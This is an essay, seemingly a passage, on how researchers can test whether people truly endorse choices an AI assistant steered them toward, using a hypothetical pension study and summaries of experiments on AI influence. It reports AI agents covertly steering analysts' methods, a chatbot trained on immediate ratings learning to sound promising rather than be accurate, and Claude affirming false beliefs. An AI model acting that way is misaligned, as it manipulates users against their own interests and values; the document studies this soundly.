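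However, the agent had already influenced the methods behind the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's stances on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could truthfully say she had followed the numbers without knowing that coin tosses had helped determine them. Analysts who called the recommendation their own had been influenced about as much as those who credited the agent.

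People asked to justify a decision may defend its last step well without ever having thought about the earlier ones. For example, an employee may correctly say that plan A has the lower annual fee, but she should also be able to say why she compared annual fees rather than the total cost over the years she expects to stay.

The results may overstate what happens in ordinary work. Herdagdelen and colleagues made the agent's stances stronger than usual to make the effect measurable, and they tested one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

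Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users. But they were also less experienced and had not been assigned to work without AI, so the agent may not explain the difference. This also makes them a poor baseline for judging the other analysts' justifications.

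Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Turner suggests a standard that could help distinguish the two. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how different choices might change the conclusions.

### Scoring a justification

Researchers could turn that standard into a score. In the pension experiment, it would take six steps.

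1. **Record values and reasons beforehand.** Employees say how long they expect to stay, how much they care about keeping costs down, and whether they mind what their savings pay for. The questions don't mention either plan. Stating a view just before the chat can make people harder to steer, so it is better to ask a few weeks earlier, as part of a general staff survey.
2. **Collect the justification without the assistant.** After the employee enrols and closes the chat, a researcher asks why she chose the plan and how she went about comparing the two. None of the assistant's text is on the screen, and she can't paste anything in. This comes before any explanation of the steer.
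3. **Trace the source of each reason.** Raters divide the answer into separate reasons and label each as coming from the employee's survey answers, the assistant's messages, both or neither. To avoid revealing which plan the assistant favoured, researchers give the raters two transcripts, one from the employee's chat and one from a colleague's chat with an assistant that favoured the other plan, without saying which is which. The label carries no points.
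4. **Check the reasons against the survey.** The employee gets two points if she connects a true fact about the plan to something she had said mattered to her. She gets one point if she mentions such a value without a relevant fact, and none for general praise.
5. **Ask for the best case against.** "What is the best reason for someone in your position to take the other plan?" A specific reason that applies to her earns two points, a reason that would matter only to other people earns one, and "I can't think of any" earns none.
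6. **Pose a changed case.** The researcher changes a fact so that the employee's own reason now favours the other plan, and asks which she would take. She gets two points for switching, or for naming something that outweighs the change. She gets none if she also switches when the researcher changes only the provider's name, because she may be agreeing with whatever the question seems to suggest.

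The maximum score is six points. Researchers might count four or more as a pass if no part scores zero, and they should set the passing rule before reading any answers.

After someone else has removed giveaways such as "the assistant recommended it", two raters should score each answer independently, without knowing the employee's condition. Language models can do some of this work. Wu used them to trace the swapped justifications, but a second round of review changed 13 labels in the group that appeared to describe the swapped answer, so people should check at least a sample of the models' work.

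Researchers could also use choice blindness to test the score itself. In a practice enrolment with no consequences, they could tell some employees that they had picked a plan they had in fact turned down, then score the employees' defence of it. If people score as high when defending a swapped plan as when defending a real choice, the score is no use. Researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, as Wu did.

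### One justification that passes and one that fails

Suppose plan A costs $250 to join and then saves $100 a year compared with plan B, so A becomes cheaper after two and a half years. The assistant favoured A for both Marcus and his colleague Ruth, and both took it.

Ruth said in the survey that she expected to stay for at least ten years and wanted to keep costs down. She writes, "I'll be here for years, so the yearly fee matters more than the cost of joining." Marcus said he wanted to save money without investing in tobacco. He writes, "Plan A is a trusted, great-value option, and it's easy to set up."

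| Part of the score | Ruth | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Source (no points) | The argument is the assistant's, but the ten years come from her survey answers | The assistant's description of A, almost word for word |
| Link to earlier values | 2: connects the fees to how long she will stay | 1: "great value" fits his wish to save, but he gives no fact to support it |
| Best case against | 2: "If I got another job next year, I'd never earn back the joining fee" | 0: "I can't think of one" |
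| Changed case | 2: takes B if she will leave in 18 months | 0: keeps A even if its annual fee rises above B's, and can't say why |
| Total | 6 | 1 |

Ruth's answer to the changed case is also correct. Over 18 months, plan A would save her $150 in annual fees, which is less than the $250 she paid to join.

Both justifications sound confident and borrow from the assistant, so judging them by fluency or source would not have distinguished them. Marcus's score shows that he hasn't yet connected plan A with what he cares about. This doesn't prove that he would reject A after seeing what B offers, but it makes his later change of mind unsurprising.

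Helen chose A because she trusted the assistant's comparison of fees. She would score badly if raters accepted only reasons about the plans, but they should score her reason like any other. Her changed case would be about the assistant. For example, she could be asked what she would do if the employer saved money every time someone picked A. If she would then want to check the fees herself, she gets the two points, because her trust depends on the facts that are supposed to justify it.

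### Comparing the scores with an unsteered group

Many people can't explain why they chose their pension, even when nobody steered them. If half of the employees whose assistant only gave facts can't explain their choice, finding the same rate among employees whose assistant steered them is no evidence against the steering. To make the two rates comparable, both groups need the same survey, questions and raters.

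The subtraction for moved choosers can also give their pass rate. In the earlier example, 65% of employees take plan A when the assistant favours it and 40% take it when the assistant favours B. Suppose 36% of all employees in the first group both take A and justify it well enough to pass, compared with 26% in the second. The pass rate is then (36 − 26)/(65 − 40), or 40%, for moved choosers and 26/40, or 65%, for people who would take A either way.

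As with endorsement, this assumes that the steer doesn't change the results of people who would have taken A anyway. The assumption is less likely to hold for justifications than for most ratings, because an assistant that argues for A gives arguments to everyone who hears it. The formula will therefore tend to overstate how well moved choosers can justify A. The changed case may be less affected than the written reasons, since memorising an argument is not enough to pass it.

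### Borrowing an argument is often just learning

People learn most of what they know about pensions or statistics from someone else. TecnoAndroid objects that both options in the Anthropic experiment were defensible, and that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. An analyst who first learned from the agent why weighting farms matters is a better analyst as a result.

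The objection is right about sources, so the source label doesn't affect the score. Ruth's argument about fees came from the assistant, but that doesn't make it worse. The label still helps researchers see how the assistant influenced people, for instance whether it gave them facts or only flattering adjectives.

The comparison with earlier values is only partly valid, because people can learn what to care about as well as which facts are true. Suppose an employee had never wondered what her savings paid for until an assistant that favoured B brought up tobacco. She now cares about it a great deal, but she loses points because it isn't in her survey answers, even though her reason is sincere. Raters could give her the points if she can connect the new concern to something she already valued, such as her work for a cancer charity. That would also make it easier for people to pass by inventing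 a connection between their earlier values and whatever the assistant stressed, so researchers should report the results with and without this rule.

The case against and the changed case are still useful tests despite the objection, because learning an argument properly includes learning when it stops applying. Someone who understands why low annual fees matter will also see why they matter less to a person who is about to leave, but someone who has only picked up the phrase "great value" won't.

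Even if every analyst in the Anthropic experiment had scored perfectly, understanding the arguments, stating the opposing case and answering the changed cases sensibly, the coin tosses would still have settled most of their choices of method. Each analyst's justification could be sound even though the pattern across all 50 reflected the agent's assigned stances more than the analysts' own views. An analyst with a perfect score, like an employee who would endorse whichever plan she was led to, may understand her choice without showing that the agent was right to favour it. If many research teams use a model with the same leanings, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

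Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Hearing the arguments for each option would address the problem more directly. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side often abandoned it when the agent disagreed.

### Good reasons, badly expressed

Some employees will lose points because they find it hard to write about pensions, perhaps due to working in a second language or having little schooling, even though they may have excellent reasons for their choice. If Dana wrote only "leaving soon, B cheaper", a careless rater might prefer Marcus's polished sentence.

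Fluent people can also score better than they deserve. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. A scoring method that rewarded plausible explanations would have favoured the agents, although the students gave the more accurate account.

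Researchers can reduce the problem by letting people answer aloud and by telling raters to ignore style. They can also ask everyone to justify an unrelated choice that nobody steered, such as a phone contract, and measure how much worse each person does when justifying the pension choice. The changed case takes few words to answer because an employee only has to pick a plan.

Random assignment should make the steered and unsteered groups about equally articulate, so comparing them is still fair. Comparing moved choosers with consistent choosers is riskier. At the insurance firm that Goldin and Reck studied, high earners were much more likely to choose consistently. If moved choosers tend to have less education, they may get lower scores for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

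With an opposite-steer design, researchers can make a better comparison, between moved choosers who defend plan A and those who defend plan B. If 40% pass when defending A and 60% when defending B, a difference in fluency is unlikely to be the reason. But plan B may be easier to defend, since "I don't want to fund tobacco" takes less explaining than a joining fee that pays for itself after two and a half years. Researchers can check this by analyzing responses to the changed case separately. If moved choosers also respond more sensibly to that case when they hold B, that is better evidence that B suits them.

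## Disclosing the influence and letting people revise

How well an employee explains plan A doesn't reliably show whether she would want to keep it after hearing about the ticked box. Researchers can find out by telling her how the assistant steered her, showing her the strongest case for each plan, and letting her choose again. They make switching free and refund any joining fee. Because her decision affects her own savings, it is better evidence of what she wants than a rating that has no effect on them.

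Still, people keep choices out of habit and drop them out of irritation, so a revision stage needs controls. Economists who study risky choices have developed several.

### What happens when people learn about a default

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had default answers. Some people learned about the defaults before filling it in and others afterwards, and they then had a chance to revise their decisions. The defaults still influenced their choices.

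In slides about the experiment, also titled *Warning*, Hagmann (2014) reports samples of 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 Carnegie Mellon University alumni. Participants answered six questions about their overall goal for care and about treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Hagmann distinguishes the resistance that disclosure might have provoked in people warned in advance from the backlash it might have provoked in people told afterwards.

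Perhaps most people were content with the default answers, but they may also not have known how to correct for the influence. Someone who learns that a box was already ticked still doesn't know what she would have chosen if it had been empty. To work that out, she has to think seriously about the other option, and a short notice doesn't help her do that. A revision test should therefore present the case for each option along with the disclosure. The directive was also hypothetical, so people had little reason to make the effort.

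### Letting people choose their own principles

When someone changes a choice, it isn't obvious whether the original or the new choice was the mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) dealt with this by first asking people which principles they wanted to follow. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

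1. **Choosing principles.** Participants saw six principles of rational choice, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. According to one of them, transitivity, a person who prefers blue to green and green to red should take blue over red. For each principle, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Mixed in were six *control rules*, each the reverse of a principle (taking red over blue, for example), and six meaningless rules that disguised the pattern.
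2. **Choosing lotteries.** Participants made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Many came from earlier studies in which people had broken the principles.
3. **Reconciling the two.** Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule they had picked, a screen showed the rule and the choices side by side and explained what the rule would have chosen. The participant could change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. This is the *reconciliation stage*. The wording was neutral, and no response was easier to justify than another.

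A random draw determined which decision counted for payment. It could select an original or revised decision from any stage, so participants had a reason to take every decision seriously.

About 85% of participants wanted each principle applied, compared with about 10% for the control rules. But wanting a principle didn't help people follow it. Those who had picked a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't picked it, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, Marcus could sincerely want to avoid tobacco and still enrol in a plan that invests in it.

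| How people dealt with a conflict | Six principles, laboratory | Control rules, laboratory | One principle, online | Its control rule, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as lottery choices that were mistaken by people's own standards, and the 13% as principles that people no longer wanted once they saw what following them involved. The 37% are harder to interpret.

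The control rules matter because some people will obey any rule that a researcher puts on a screen. When participants resolved a conflict, they sided with the principle 79% of the time, but with the control rule only 36%. A general tendency to follow rules should raise both figures, so the gap between them is better evidence of endorsement than the 79% alone. Compliance is still a concern, because in over a third of the resolved conflicts with control rules, people changed their choices to obey a rule that the researchers had designed to be unappealing.

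In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and tested only the independence principle, which holds that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after the same third lottery is mixed into both. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 31% of conflicts, but they did the same for its reverse. Without this comparison, the first result would look like moderate support for the principle.

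### Do people see their violations as mistakes?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time. People revised significantly more towards the principle than towards its control rule in only two cases out of six: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter holds that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Some of the remaining comparisons were very weak, since two of the control rules produced only seven or eight conflicts each.

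The same team then tested the irrelevant-alternatives principle on 451 new people online. This time 78% picked the principle, but 51% also picked its reverse. People who picked the principle and then broke it changed a lottery choice to correct 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule. The original finding held for this principle, though the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory.

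In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four principles on 237 people at a laboratory in Bonn. They left out the control rules because absurd alternatives may make an ordinary principle look more attractive. They also let everyone revise, including people whose choices were already consistent, and showed each person all their choices relating to a principle at once.

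Their lotteries gave people a reason to break the principles. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first had a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first therefore had better odds, but the same random number decided both results, and whenever the second lottery paid €30, the first paid nothing. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 by choosing the first might knowingly take the second.

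Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the principle and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is about whom to count. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who hadn't picked the principle at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by around 30 points for every principle, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

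The Bayreuth definitions, by contrast, make a violation more likely to count as intentional. If a person never picked the principle, broke it and then changed nothing, the violation is classed as intentional. It is classed as a mistake only if the person corrects it. Participants also had to press a "Make Changes" button before they could revise anything. In 29% of the intentional cases, people had changed their view of the principle, so some had clearly reconsidered. In the other 71%, they ended with the view they started with, and some may just have wanted to finish.

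For the pension test, it is safest to offer revision to everyone. If researchers offered it only to employees who had objected to tobacco and then taken plan A, they would find many mistakes but very few people who had never cared about tobacco. Control rules are still worth including, but in a separate, randomly chosen group, to show whether including these rules makes the sensible ones more popular.

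### Showing people two of their own choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without asking them to endorse any principle. They described the same investments in several ways. For example, a risky plan might appear once as a two-step gamble and once as a single gamble with the same overall odds.

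When a student's answers differed, the student saw both on a screen and had to say whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match then said which one they preferred. They could also change their minds and keep the two different choices, or reverse both.

As a control, the researchers showed students some pairs of choices that already matched. Among the 237 students who attended two sessions a few weeks apart, 46.0% of the mismatched pairs ended up matching after a prompt, but students changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. Evidently, an invitation to reconsider is not enough to make people change their answers.

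This control doesn't account for the wording shown with mismatched pairs. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that "but" hints at an error and recommend "and" instead. The matching pairs had no such hint, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how many students responded to it.

Across both sessions, mismatches fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. But on the question of whether an alternative that someone has already given up should affect later choices, the rate began and ended at about 14%. This suggests that students weren't just making their answers consistent to please the researchers.

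When students explained their revisions, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation complicates any test of this kind, because an employee who leaves plan A after a reflection stage may be rejecting the assistant's influence or may have formed a new preference during that stage.

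### Revising a choice made with an AI assistant

In the pension experiment, researchers could add questions about principles to the staff survey. Employees would decide whether to let rules such as these pick a pension for them:

- "Put me in the plan that will cost me least over the time I expect to stay."
- "Keep my savings out of tobacco, even if it costs me $100 a year."
- "Put me in the plan that will cost me most over the time I expect to stay." (This is a control rule.)

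Marcus picks the tobacco rule and later takes plan A. After he enrols, a screen shows him the rule next to his plan, and he can switch to B, drop the rule, or keep both. If he drops the rule because he decides $100 a year is too much to pay for it, he has endorsed A, and the assistant may have helped him by making him consider the price. A test that only compared his choice with his earlier values would have counted this as a failure.

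The conflict has to be easy to see. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people corrected violations of the simpler principles but not the complicated ones because they could recognise only the simpler violations. An employee can tell at once that plan A invests in tobacco, but she may not follow a conflict about how two sets of fees add up over eleven years. If she doesn't resolve that conflict, researchers shouldn't assume that she approves.

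The disclosure should cover which plan the assistant favoured, how it did so, who decided this and whether they gain from it. An opposite-steer design allows an unusually even-handed version:

"We tossed a coin to decide which plan your assistant would favour. Yours favoured plan A. It listed A first, described it more warmly, recommended it and ticked its box. Half of your colleagues had an assistant that did the same for plan B."

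This wording doesn't imply that either plan is better. An employer who steers everyone towards A can't use it, and some employees could read "we set up the assistant to favour plan A" as a recommendation while others read it as a confession. With either wording, researchers should check that people understood the disclosure, since many participants in Michaelsen's experiments couldn't report what their disclosure had said.

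Suppose the researchers then let everyone choose again, with these results:

| Share of each group | Assistant favoured A | Assistant favoured B |
|---|---|---|
| Took A at first | 65% | 40% |
| Took A and kept it | 49% | 38% |
| Took B and switched to A | 1% | 6% |
| In plan A at the end | 50% | 44% |

The coin toss originally changed plan A's share by 25 points. After revision the difference is 6 points, so about a quarter of the steer's effect remained after the disclosure and the arguments for both plans.

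The same subtraction shows how many moved choosers keep their plan. For plan A, the share is (49 − 38)/(65 − 40), or 44%, compared with 95% of the people who would have chosen A either way. For plan B, it is (54 − 34)/(60 − 35), or 80%. So more than half of the people the assistant moved to A leave it when they get the chance, compared with a fifth of those it moved to B. As before, this assumes that the direction of the steer doesn't change how consistent choosers respond.

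### Preventing a second steer

The assistant could explain its own behaviour, and many AI products already show users some of the reasoning behind an answer. But an explanation of why the assistant recommended plan A is also an argument for plan A.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 752 people. Participants acted as hiring managers. For each of 40 job candidates, they made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and decided again, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw either brief or longer reasoning.

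For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This rating mattered more than the other two, and the researchers told participants that the AI didn't have it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
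|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning deferred to the AI more, even though they knew it lacked the most useful piece of information. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on what they knew themselves. The effect is modest, and part of the smaller gain may have arisen because reasoning slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was sensible, which left less room for improvement afterwards. Even so, the extra deference is a good reason to keep the assistant's reasoning out of the reflection stage. Marcus knows how he feels about tobacco and the assistant may not, and a careful account of its fee calculations could lead him to give his own concern less weight. A shorter account might not help, since brief and extensive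 reasoning had similar effects.

Someone else should therefore deliver the disclosure and the case for each plan, after the chat has closed. A satisfied member of each plan could write the best case for it, at the same length, and a pension specialist could check the facts. Alternatively, a different AI model could draft both cases if it got identical instructions for each. Employees should read the two cases in random order. The cases don't have to be equally persuasive, because if A is cheaper for most employees, more of them will stay in A after reading honest arguments.

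It is harder to tell whether the writers have made one side's argument stronger. Benjamin and colleagues raise this problem about older experiments in which people read arguments for and against a principle, because nobody knew which side was argued more forcefully. Asking readers to rate the arguments may not settle this. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants preferred the argument against a principle in two problems, yet in one of them most people's choices followed the principle.

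The reflection stage may itself steer employees. Researchers can test for this by commissioning two sets of arguments from different writers and randomly assigning each employee to read one set. If 50% of employees end up in plan A after reading one set and 62% after reading the other, the writers' choices shifted the result by 12 percentage points, and the researchers should report both results. This check is especially important when the stage appears to work well, because a strongly one-sided stage would also remove the difference between the two groups of employees by sending nearly everyone to the same plan.

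### When people keep a plan out of inertia

Some employees will stay in plan A because they don't want to fill in another form, or because switching would mean admitting that a chatbot had influenced them. A researcher who counted them as endorsing A would repeat the employer's mistake of treating a ticked box as endorsement.

Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of this. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to reconcile a given principle and 40% at their last, though the increase could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay a dollar to make a choice themselves instead of having a rule determine it. They picked more rules, ran into more conflicts, and left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A long series of requests to reconsider will therefore make people look more committed than they are.

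The remedy is to make everyone choose again. Employees get a blank form that doesn't show their current plan, and choosing either plan takes the same number of clicks. Anyone who doesn't complete the form keeps their current plan, but researchers count them separately, not as endorsing it.

Requiring an active choice removes only some of the inertia, because people remember what they chose. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants had to state whether they wanted to keep the rule and whether to keep their lottery choices. They still left 40% of conflicts unresolved, compared with 47% for the same principle in the laboratory, where participants could leave a conflict unresolved by doing nothing. The difference wasn't significant, and the two groups were too dissimilar for a clean comparison.

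Asking people to choose again also creates a new problem, because people waver. Even the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions made the same initial choice only 72.5% of the time, though nobody had told them of any influence in the meantime. A person with no strong preference between two pensions may likewise pick a different one on a different day.

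To separate inertia from wavering, researchers can randomly divide the steered employees into three groups. Suppose that, of those in plan A, 10% leave when they are told about the steer and have to request a change, 25% leave when they are told and must choose again, and 5% leave when they must choose again without being told. The 15-point difference between the first two groups is then due to inertia, and wavering can explain only a small part of the 25%.

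### When people switch out of annoyance or politeness

An employee who discovers that software has been influencing her may leave plan A out of resentment. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) links learning about a default that goes against one's preferences to psychological reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their freedom. People who felt more reactance were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes. Michaelsen found that people thought less of the designer after late disclosure, which is consistent with reactance.

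Other employees may switch because they think the researcher wants them to. Telling people about a hidden influence and then offering them another choice is close to asking them to show their independence. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, students explained only about 1% of their revisions by saying they had chosen what the experimenters seemed to want, but people who are trying to please a researcher may not admit it.

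Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results leave room for the same suspicion. People with below-average scores on a short reasoning test changed their lottery choices to fit the principle in 36% of conflicts and dropped the principle in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their lottery choices took 28 seconds to respond, compared with 41 for those who dropped the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a fast response can signal a strong preference. It could equally come from someone who assumes the principle must be right.

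Researchers can estimate the size of these reactions by giving disclosures to employees whose assistant only stated facts. They falsely tell some of those who chose plan A that the assistant had favoured it. They tell others something true but irrelevant, such as which company built the assistant. Then everyone chooses again.

Suppose 5% leave plan A after the irrelevant disclosure and 12% after the false one. The 5% matches the rate among steered employees who heard nothing, so a notice alone doesn't make people leave. The employees given the false disclosure hadn't been steered, so the other 7 points are a reaction to being told they had, whether from annoyance or a wish to please. About half of the 25% who left after a true disclosure would probably have left after the same disclosure even if the assistant hadn't steered them.

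This changes the estimate for moved choosers. In the group steered to A, 16% of all employees took A and then left. The earlier calculation assumed that only 2 of those 16 points came from people who would have taken A either way. If 12% of such people leave because of the disclosure itself, they account for about 5 points. That leaves about 11 points for moved choosers, who make up 25% of all employees, so 45% of them reject plan A instead of 56%. The correction is approximate because moved choosers may find the disclosure more believable and resent it more.

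Researchers who give employees a false disclosure must tell them the truth before the study ends and let them choose again, so that nobody is left in a pension they picked because of a lie. A gentler alternative is to say that some versions of the assistant favour plan A. This is true and raises the same suspicion, though probably less strongly.

It also helps to look at who switches. Marcus's move to plan B fits the concern about tobacco he expressed in his survey answers. If Ruth, who wanted the cheaper plan, moves to B an hour after learning about the coin toss, annoyance is the more likely explanation, and she may well want plan A back once it wears off.

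## Endorsement weeks later, and after preferences have changed

An employee who chooses again an hour after learning that the assistant steered her has not yet paid a year's fees, changed jobs or talked to a colleague in the other plan. If researchers ask her again months or years later, she will know more about the results of her choice, and the effect of the assistant's warm description of plan A will have had time to fade, so her approval is less likely to be left over from the chat.

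The effect of a chat can last for months. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was still present two months later. A long wait before asking people about a choice also gives them time to get used to it, and even to change what they care about.

The date of the follow-up matters too. With the fees in Ruth's example, members of plan A are $150 behind members of plan B after one year and $250 ahead after five. A survey after one year would find more regret about plan A than a survey after five, even if nobody's opinion of fees had changed. It is safer to ask at least twice, including once after plan A's savings have arrived.

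Some employees will have left before the follow-up survey. Plan A suits early leavers worst, and they are no longer on the staff list. Suppose 100 employees chose A and 30 of them left within two years. If 56 of the 70 who stayed endorse A, a survey of current staff gives an endorsement rate of 80%. But if only 6 of the 30 leavers would endorse it, the rate among all 100 is 62%. Researchers should collect personal contact details at the start so that they can reach leavers like Dana.

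### Regret, reversal and wanting the same help again

*Regret* means wishing one had chosen differently, and it can follow a good decision. An employee who expects to stay for ten years is right to take A, but she may well regret it if she loses her job after one. Researchers can separate bad luck from a bad decision by also asking, "Knowing only what you knew then, would you choose the same plan?" They should put the same questions to people who went against the assistant, who can regret refusing its advice, as Owen does. They should also show everyone what the other plan would have cost them, because people who never see the alternative rarely regret missing it.

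*Actual reversal* means undoing the choice, for example by switching to plan B. Researchers can measure this from the employer's records without a questionnaire, but a low switching rate is weak evidence of endorsement because people may stay with a plan out of inertia. If people who chose A because of the steer switch more often than those who would have chosen A anyway, that is better evidence against endorsement. This measure doesn't work for irreversible choices, such as having an operation.

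*Wanting the same help again* concerns the adviser rather than the plan. Before the next decision, perhaps about health insurance, researchers could tell employees how the pension assistant behaved and let them choose between that assistant and one that only gives facts. Helen would probably choose the pension assistant again. Someone else might be happy with plan A but not want further help from the assistant that recommended it.

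An employee may ask for the same assistant again only because they are used to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Repeated use changed how competent and useful they found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The comparison therefore needs a group that has used a facts-only assistant for just as long.

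### When approval falls after the outcome is known

Knowing the outcome can change people's ratings within minutes. Companies often train chatbots on the ratings people give right after a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that these ratings depend on what people expect to happen next, which a chatbot can influence. Training on such ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to sound promising instead of being right. The paper proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

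Researchers trained two versions of the open model Llama-3-8B to advise shoppers. One learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings made with hindsight, with another AI model playing the shopper in both cases. Then 200 people each tried one version. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot's service out of five. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

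| Chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Shoppers' first ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, although one was much worse. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0 and the cheapest suitable product scored 1, shoppers averaged −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the other. People who gave the better chatbot high first ratings tended to have made better purchases, but there was no detectable connection between ratings and purchases for the worse one.

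Choices in the experiment were easier to judge than most real ones because the researchers told each shopper what to want. Once the shopper knew whether the television had 8K resolution, there was little left to dispute about the choice. A pension statement could similarly settle whether Ruth was right about the fees, but Marcus can't use one to decide how much tobacco should matter to him.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar gap between early approval and later regret in ordinary use of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could give people false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

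| Distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude gives her wrong ideas about which other jobs would suit her | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | She puts job titles or pay above the creative work she really values | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | She sends a cover letter by Claude that leaves out her real motives | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

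"Potential" means that a conversation could have this effect. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm in moderate cases, so the last column isn't a fraction of the one before it. Rates were much higher on personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion.

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average for each of the three. When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval was below average for distorted value judgements and actions, but still above average for distorted beliefs.

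This comparison is between different conversations, not the same people at two times, so it doesn't show approval turning into regret. The drop also comes partly from how the researchers decided that someone had acted against their values. Regret was one of the signs they used, and people who express regret in a chat are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

In one group of around 50 cases, people used Claude's drafts or coaching for messages they sent to dates, ex-partners and relatives. Many immediately regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if someone expressed it in the same chat. The figures leave out anyone who regretted a message days later and told only a friend, so the true rate could be much higher.

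People who acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Some ended relationships or lost money over conspiracy theories Claude had affirmed, and still thanked it for opening their eyes. If researchers had treated a lack of regret as endorsement, they would have counted the most thoroughly misled people as satisfied.

### Following advice, and feeling settled about it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

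By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had mostly received suggestions about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed even the advice that was most consequential or hardest to undo.

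The results for well-being were different. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the second survey, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. Those whose chatbot had their personal details were doing slightly better than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group.

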